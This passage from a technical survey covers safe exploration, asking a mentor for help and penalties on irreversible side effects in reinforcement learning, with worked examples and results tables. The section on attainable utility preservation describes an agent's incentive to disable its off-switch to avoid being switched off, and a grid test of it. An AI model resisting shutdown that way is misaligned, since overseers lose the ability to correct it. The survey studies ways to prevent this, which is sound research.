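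The new policy trains inside this model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The learner then gets a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still have collected, so it learns to stay within the budget by itself whenever that brings more reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the constraint and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cautious policy is safe in every environment the agent initially considers possible and that the model's error margins are correct.

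SOOPER met the constraint throughout training in all five tasks where the simulator differed from the environment in which the agent then learned. It also met the constraint in all five training runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. But the constraint limits the *expected* cost, so an agent can satisfy it and still occasionally hit a tyre. SOOPER also resets the agent after every episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents SageDynX, an algorithm that needs no resets and is still safe and close to optimal when the dynamics are unknown.

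### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the designer can vouch for before training starts.

| Known beforehand | Method | Guarantee | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the possible environments | $\delta$-safe exploration (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Return probability of at least $\delta$ for each plan | To the state where the plan began |
| Where actions lead, a safe start, $L$ | SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | No violations, with high probability | To the safe set |
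| Forbidden states, a rough model, $L$ | SEE (Yang and colleagues) | No violations | None |
| A backup controller and its safe region | Shielding (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Limited total risk of a violation | To the safe region |
| A cautious policy | SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Expected cost within budget, with high probability | None |
| Recorded violations | Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | None | To a nearby state with less risk |

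Every guarantee in the table fails if the knowledge in the first column is wrong. A designer who is unsure of $L$ but has a well-tested controller is better off building on the controller. Recovery RL suits tasks where the robot can survive a few violations, such as knocking over a block. If the robot has to work for months without anyone to reset it, the last column matters most, because SEE and SOOPER rely on resets.

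The violation count alone is a poor basis for comparison, since a robot that never leaves its dock also has no violations. Designers often set $L$ too high to be safe, which can drastically reduce exploration. In the position-and-velocity task of Yang and colleagues, the true value of $L$ is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, SEE still found the whole safe zone, in 10 rounds instead of 8. With an estimate of 2.00, only 16% too high, it found 1% of the zone and stopped after two rounds. Exploration was almost as sensitive to the starting knowledge. Halving the radius of the region where the agent knew the dynamics exactly cut the explored share from 100% to 0.4%. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of $L$ and lowering it gradually until the zone is large enough to be useful, but never below the true value. Since the designer doesn't know the true value, this requires measurements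 from the real system.

Safety margins also reduce the area an agent can explore. The rover of Turchetta and colleagues could climb 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25, which rules out slopes that rise 47 to 58 centimetres per metre. The rover also left some safe ground near the crater unexplored, because it would have needed more measurements to be sure the ground was safe. More measurements don't always help, because in the method of Murali and colleagues the margin of error never falls below $L$ times the radius over which the agent averages its measurements. A smaller radius lowers this limit, but fewer measurements then count towards each estimate, so the rover has to spend longer on ground it already knows before it can move on.

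## Asking for help or declining to act

In the two-door example, the impossibility proof no longer applies if the robot can ask a mentor who knows which door to choose. The mentor points to door 1 in environment A and door 2 in environment B, so the robot's choice can depend on its environment, and asking once reduces its regret to zero.

An agent that asks for help at every step may save its mentor no work, so theorists study how few questions are enough. The number depends on how much the agent can infer from one answer about situations it has not asked about.

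### Inferring safety from an advisor's habits

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for an agent that can either act itself or let an advisor act in its place and see what the advisor did. The advisor can perform poorly overall, but it must never take an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability.

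The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable and chooses among the rest by a form of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes an unsafe one. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

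Suppose the agent faces the two doors, has drawn environment A and wants to take door 1. In environment B the advisor would never take door 1, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes door 1, which rules out B, so the agent learns which environment it is in without taking a risk.

With an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the bound on regret grows in proportion to $H^{3/4}$ and the bound on the number of delegations in proportion to $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of a million steps, these factors are about 32,000 and 32. The constants can be large, because both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. A list of 1,000 hypotheses multiplies them by more than 30,000.

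The agent can eventually perform much better than its advisor. In a task without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and the agent still approaches the optimal reward.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) studies another kind of help, in which the learner specifies a policy and asks for a rollout showing what happens when that policy runs from the current state. The learner can then see where an action leads without committing to it. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what the paper calls active regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, and the number of rollout steps grows in proportion to $\log T$. For a million steps, these are 1,000 and about 14, up to constants.

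Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that both bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case grow in proportion to $T$. A further, practical obstacle is that someone has to run the policy without causing the damage it might do, which probably takes an accurate simulator or an expendable robot.

### Assuming the worst

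Kosoy's method and the rollout method both need a finite number of states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops this requirement. Its agent can consider every environment that a computer can simulate, including those in which no situation recurs.

The agent ranks the environments by probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which is the policy's lowest value in any of the selected environments. For example, if four environments have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ considers the first three. If a shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, its pessimistic value is 0, so the agent prefers a detour worth 0.5 in all three. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent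 would ignore the third environment and take the shortcut.

Since such an agent avoids anything new, the mentor has to explore. At each step, the agent samples one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve there. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent hands over control with probability 15%. It always hands over control if its own pessimistic value is 0.

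Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor falls to zero. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so the courier with the wrecked van would count as a success by this measure alone.

A theorem about precedent closes the gap. It applies to any event that has never happened and that a computer could detect within the limits set for the agent's models. By moving $\beta$ close enough to 1, the designer can make it as unlikely as desired that the agent will ever be the first to cause the event. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it.

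The proof is the mirror image of the one about agents that try everything. This time, the agent allows for an environment that matches the true one until the event happens and then pays nothing forever. No observation can tell the two apart before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the bad one, in which causing the event is worth 0. The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most

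$$\frac{1-\beta}{w},$$

where $w$ is the probability the agent initially gave to the bad environment. If $w$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes $\beta = 0.99999999$.

This protection also applies to good events. If the room behind the warehouse's one-way door gives the most reward, a very pessimistic agent still won't enter until the mentor takes it there. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent is computationally tractable only with very simple sets of models. Their performance results do not show how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

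### Similar states, similar advice

Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without beliefs about whole environments. They assume instead that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states, which they call local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ the mentor's action. The assumption is that for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

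$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \leq L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

If $L$ is 0.01 per metre, using advice from a spot three metres away adds at most 3 percentage points to the risk. SafeMDP needs the value of a similar constant as an input. The agent here doesn't need the value of $L$, although a larger $L$ weakens the guarantee.

The assumption alone is not enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose the states are points on a line, divided into 10,000 equally likely sections, and each section has its own safe action out of two. The wrong action's risk of causing a catastrophe rises steadily from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe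 is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is never at risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the worst-case chance of avoiding a catastrophe goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of states for which the class contains every combination of answers. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $x$ metres", $d$ is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the states are not too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary can present the states in any order, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, must be finite.

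### An agent that asks when it is on unfamiliar ground

In 2024, this line of work covered only the avoidance of catastrophes, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. Their agent works as follows:

1. A default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lets the policies vote.
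2. The agent looks up the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and records the state and the answer.
5. It also asks at random moments, with a fixed probability per step, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

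Familiarity depends on the action as well as the place. If a robot has often passed a spot near a ledge where the mentor told it to go straight, and the default learner now proposes a turn, the agent has to ask the mentor for help.

The proof uses three reductions, each turning a method for one problem into a method for another, so any good learner can serve as the default.

Plaut and colleagues start from a learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step, since good algorithms of this kind already exist. They first convert it into one that asks for the answer at random, about $k$ times in $T$ steps, and learns only from those answers. The converted algorithm makes up to $T/k$ times as many mistakes as the original would make in $k$ steps.

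The familiarity check then limits the harm of each mistake. When the agent acts on its own, the mentor has already taken the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The total excess risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times $L\varepsilon$.

For states with $n$ dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. With $n = 2$ and a million steps, the agent asks roughly 100,000 random questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Ignoring unknown constants, a learner that heard every answer for 100,000 steps would make about $d \log 100{,}000 \approx 11.5\,d$ mistakes. Hearing only one answer in ten raises this to $115\,d$. Each mistake adds at most $0.01L$, so the total excess risk is at most about $1.15\,dL$. Covering a square of side 1 with recorded states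 takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ further questions.

In general, for a run of planned length $T$, the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and the total excess risk shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithms. The total excess risk is lower for longer planned runs because the designer sets a stricter familiarity threshold for them, but it can only accumulate within a run.

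The last reduction, from avoiding catastrophes to earning reward, leaves the algorithm unchanged. Avoiding one particular catastrophe does not ensure reward, since a robot that stands in Aisle forever avoids Pit but earns nothing. But the agent never observes the risks, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Failing to reach Dock when the mentor would have could be one such catastrophe. The agent is therefore in each set of states almost as often as the mentor would be. If these probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most $\delta$ per step by being in worse states, plus a small amount by choosing worse actions.

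The final theorem bounds the regret in multichain MDPs, even with infinitely many states, by the order of

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d \log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the states can be more concentrated. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the term $1/\sigma$ disappears. The number of questions grows with the same power of $T$, times a factor that depends on $d$, $\sigma$ and the size of the region the agent visits. The comparison starts the agent and mentor from the same state, so it includes the full loss from a wrecked van.

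### How many questions that is

The table omits all constants and logarithms, so it shows how the rates behave but does not predict how many questions a real system would ask.

| Dimensions of the state | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Excess risk, relative scale | Steps in the run before only 1% need a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | $10^{12}$ |
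| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 | $10^{44}$ |

The agent asks for help at one step in ten with two dimensions, and at more than half of all steps with ten. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a mentor needs more than 800 hours to answer 100,000 questions and about 4,400 hours to answer 530,000. At one step per second, a run of $10^{12}$ steps lasts more than 30,000 years.

During a run of fixed length, the agent asks fewer questions about unfamiliar states as its record fills up, but it keeps asking random questions at the same rate until the last step. "Becoming self-sufficient" means that in a longer run, the agent asks questions on a smaller share of the steps.

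The safety guarantee is also weak at these lengths. In the example with two dimensions and a million steps, the bound on the excess risk was $1.15\,dL$. For $d = L = 1$, the bound is 1.15, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They trace the high exponent to the number of questions needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space, and suggest giving the agent a set of recorded answers at the start. The number of dimensions matters most for a designer. An agent that judges familiarity by two or three quantities, such as speed and distance, may be feasible, but one that compares states along dozens of independent dimensions would ask for help almost constantly.

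### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it sees a new situation and either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. They model irreversible damage as an unlimited loss in one round, and the agent's actions don't affect the next situation.

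An agent that abstains gives up at most 1 in reward per round, but it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted. To learn anything, it has to follow the policy somewhere. Liaw and Plaut make this possible by also assuming that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. With $L = 2$, following the policy at a distance of 10 can never lose more than 20, so a designer can limit the worst loss by limiting the distance. In the version of the two-door example where the robot could wait outside, it had no such information about what was behind the door.

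Their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar situation, and not where earlier results show that acting does harm. The region is larger for longer runs, which can tolerate a larger single loss. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, expected regret grows more slowly than time. As with the mentor, the regret bound gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions.

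Liaw and Plaut also prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always follows its policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution doesn't help if every situation the agent meets is far from any familiar one. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, every situation is at distance 1,000, and $L = 1$. Following the policy may gain 1 each round or lose 999 each round. An agent that tries it once loses 999 in the bad case, and one that never tries it misses out on 1,000 in the good case. When the distance grows with the length of the run in this way, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

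### Calling for a rescue

Engineers who train robots often have a milder problem, in which the robot gets stuck in a state it can't leave without a person's help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the agent can't get from it back to where it started, as when a robot arm pushes an object off the table. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such states and calls for a person when the estimated probability of being able to return falls below 0.5. The agent asks for help only after it is judged to be stuck, but nobody has to watch it all the time.

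The person resets the scene and labels which of the recent states were irreversible. This takes few labels because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first irreversible state by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch. A recording of 200,000 steps needs about 18 labels. The agent then learns to avoid irreversible states because PAINT assigns them a lower value than any the agent could get elsewhere.

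Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. In a maze with trenches, it needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 visited states, whereas two safe-exploration methods needed a label for every state. With a robot arm, it needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, about one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version with perfect information about when it was stuck.

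In the maze, the classifier also marked harmless areas away from the path as irreversible. Xie and colleagues consider this useful because it leaves less to explore, but it would be a problem if the goal later moved to one of those areas. They also warn that if an agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise them, and the agent may stay stuck for a long time before asking for help.

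They prove that a more accurate classifier leads to a better policy, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a classifier that is off by at most 0.01 in every state could reduce the policy's value by up to 200 under this bound, although no policy can have a value above 100.

In these experiments, "irreversible" means that the robot can't undo the outcome itself. A person can put a mug back on the table but can't restore one that has shattered. PAINT therefore reduces the amount of supervision needed when a person can repair every mistake. When some mistakes can't be repaired, the agent needs to ask *before* it acts. Approval steps in software agents serve the same purpose.

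### When the assumptions fail

An agent that imitates its mentor inherits the mentor's risks. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a million steps on average, its chance of getting through a million steps without one is 37%, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent's chance is close to that. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. Kosoy's agent is even more vulnerable to its advisor's mistakes, because it treats everything the advisor might do as safe.

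Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never happen to take those actions when acting alone. A designer who relies on these theorems should therefore have the mentor choose the action, rather than only approve or veto the agent's proposals.

The mentor also has to answer in time. In all the models with a mentor, the environment doesn't change while the agent waits. That is realistic for a medical scan that a doctor can review the next day, but not for a car moving at motorway speed.

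Plaut and colleagues' agent judges familiarity by the distance between states, which it must calculate perfectly. They liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone treats two very different cases as alike. The agent then acts without asking for help, so counting its requests does not reveal the error.

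Designers can collect pairs of states that look alike but need different actions, and check whether the agent asks for help when it moves from one to the other. If it doesn't, a smaller distance threshold $\varepsilon$ may help, but the agent will ask more often everywhere. With ten dimensions, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of recorded states needed to cover the same region by about 1,000.

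Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining does no harm in any situation. This is reasonable for a program that sorts X-rays, which can leave a difficult one for a doctor. But a helicopter can't stop flying in mid-air, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do more harm than one that continues. In such systems, declining to act means switching to a controller that can land the helicopter or stop the bleeding, and the designer has to make sure that controller works from every state in which the agent might decline.

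## Choosing actions when the objective may be wrong

An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still cause permanent harm if the instructions are wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. The designers can correct the reward function immediately, but the equipment stays broken, so the robot may no longer be able to do well under the corrected function.

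Permanence matters when someone may later want an action reversed, which is more likely the less sure the designers are of the objective. If they were certain of it, permanence alone would not reduce an action's value, so an action worth +10 would still be worth +10 if nobody could reverse it.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a warehouse robot is told to clear a shelf and could crush the crates on it. With probability 0.6, the owner wants the crates crushed, and crushing them is worth +10. Otherwise, crushing them is worth −10. Crushing them now is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the robot asks first, it crushes the crates only if the owner wants it to, but the delay subtracts 1. Asking is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ on average.

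Suppose the robot can instead move the crates to a back room, for the same benefit, and can undo a wrong move with a total loss of 2. Moving them without asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2$, slightly more than asking.

Acting at once avoids the loss of 1 from waiting but adds an expected loss from the cases where the owner would want the action reversed. This expected loss is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ for crushing the crates and $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ for moving them. With these losses, the robot should crush the crates without asking only if it is more than 90% sure that the owner wants it. The threshold for moving them is 50%.

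In economics, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, used a version of their model in which a planner can develop land in either of two periods but can never restore it. The planner learns the value of preserving the land only in the second period. If the planner would otherwise develop the land at some point, developing it in the first period makes sense only if the immediate gain exceeds the discounted expected loss in the cases where the planner would later want the land back.

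*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines the quasi-option value as the value of postponing a decision and learning something, minus the value of postponing it and learning nothing. In the crate example, a robot that waits but gets no answer from the owner is left with $2 - 1 = 1$, so the quasi-option value is $5 - 1 = 4$. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation omits the quasi-option value and would approve crushing the crates because the expected value of crushing them is positive.

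The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if the missing information can't be obtained, and that delay can itself do irreversible harm. Countries that postpone spending on climate policy until the science is clearer avoid a cost they could not recover, but the climate keeps warming while they wait.

### Charging the agent for lost options

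The crate calculation needs a probability for each thing the owner might want. Designers who can't list the possibilities can instead penalise the agent for closing off options in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the agent's actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. An agent with the task of making an omelette can still break eggs, but it has a reason to walk around a vase if the detour takes only a few steps.

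The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking another hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent could have reached. Their relative reachability measure is

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\, R(b; x_i) - R(c; x_i)\right),$$

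where $c$ is the agent's current state, $b$ is the baseline state, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the states of the environment. The reachability $R(x;y)$ is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^N$ that any policy can achieve, where $N$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$.

In the warehouse with the one-way door, a robot in Aisle can reach all four locations, while a robot in Annex can reach only Annex. Entering Annex therefore closes off three of the four locations, and $d_{RR} = 0.75$. Falling into Pit gives the same value, so the choice between them depends on the reward. If Annex gives a reward of 0.9 per step and Dock gives 0.5, and the robot incurs the penalty once with $\beta = 10$, then moving to Annex carries a penalty of 7.5, which the higher reward makes up for after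 19 steps. The robot stays out of Pit because Pit gives no reward.

Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small environments. For larger ones, they suggest using a set of representative states. An agent could also use estimates of reversibility learned from experience, but errors in those estimates would affect its choices.

### What to compare with

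The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate these incentives in small grid environments, where they score the agent from 0 for the harmful behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour.

Comparing the current state with the starting state penalises any lasting change, whoever causes it. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to walk to a goal, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent penalised using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

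A designer can instead use the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But the agent may undo its own work. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. With discounted reachability, the agent collected the reward, put the vase back on the belt and scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent without a penalty. Relative reachability without discounting avoided this because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

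The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for just that step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once. This baseline did well in both environments. However, comparing the two states immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from each of the two states onward and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment.

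A third environment tests the measure of deviation. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays permanently, or to the side, which takes slightly longer. Even if it pushes the box to the side, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure is therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent scored 0 with every baseline. With relative reachability it scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the side.

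All these results are averages over 20 runs with a favourable choice of $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the true objective, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who isn't sure of the objective can't choose $\beta$ this way.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless by comparison. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

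### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and the agent learns how well it could do on each of them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best discounted reward it could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

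$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after some action. The absolute changes add up to $0 + 3 + 1 = 4$, which is 20% of the do-nothing total of 20. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.13.

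The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because otherwise the agent could have a reason to avoid correction. If designers are about to switch it off and it does not intervene, it can achieve almost nothing on any goal. Disabling the off-switch would therefore count as a large gain, which a penalty on losses alone would ignore. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages useful changes.

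Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions, which contained no information about what to avoid.

| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
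|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
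| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Full AUP uses the stepwise baseline and looks nine steps ahead with a perfect model. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. By their account, AUP did better in the table more because of these design choices than because it switched from states to goals.

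In the crate environment, five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, damaged equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget.

The model-free version failed the off-switch test because its penalty compares acting with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling it now has a value of 250, while doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step has a value of 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

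The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the agent finishes its task. In most of the environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses everything it could still have earned on the auxiliary goals. This loss reduces the value of reaching the goal from 1 to $1 - \lambda$, so the agent never goes there if $\lambda$ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In the crate environment, however, the side effects returned when $\lambda$ was too small, so the designer has to stop lowering it before that point.

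Both penalties measure what the *agent* can still do. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key, it can still get to everything inside, so the penalty may be close to zero even though its owner can't get in. To prevent this, a designer would have to measure the owner's options as well.

Overman and Bayati (2026) tested the idea more recently in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They used scores from several overseers in place of auxiliary goals and adjusted the weight after each result, which kept violations close to a chosen rate in coding tasks and text games. However, a target rate offers little protection when a single violation cannot be undone.

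### When the goal keeps changing

Waiting for information helps only if the information is still true when the agent acts on it. In the MIT thesis *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, Mayer (2024) studied robots that help a person whose goal changes over time. In these games, the goal moved between nodes on a map with two or four nodes, and an irreversible action permanently removed one of the possible moves.

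Mayer expected that a robot that allows for changing preferences might be more reluctant to act irreversibly. Instead, when the person acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions the more often the goal moved. When the person acted optimally, the robot rarely took any.

A variation on the crate example shows how changing preferences can favour acting quickly. Suppose that, after the robot asks, the owner's wishes reverse with probability $q$ before the result matters. Asking is then worth $6(1-2q) - 1$ and crushing the crates immediately is worth $2(1-2q)$. If $q = 0.1$, asking is worth 3.8 and crushing 1.6, so the robot should still ask. If $q = 0.4$, asking is worth 0.2 and crushing 0.4, so the robot should act at once because the answer is no longer worth the delay.

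Mayer's robots may have behaved as they did for other reasons, and games with two or four nodes can't establish how a robot would behave in a real building. But a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will become more careful just because it expects people to change their minds.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could also try to make the objective accurate enough to need no correction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much the objective would have to contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely.

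In their model, the designer assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and an outcome can be the whole future course of events. The agent doesn't know these values and instead maximises a proxy reward, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the best policy for the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the expected true rewards of these two robots.

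Let $\epsilon$ be the average true reward from maximising the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's values, plus half its standard deviation. The theorem states that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the average probability, over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, for the outcome where this is highest. It appears because one safe target isn't enough. If the agent can't reach it, it needs another, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives.

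For $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, if $p$ is one in a billion, and at least 500 terabytes if $p$ is one in $10^{15}$.

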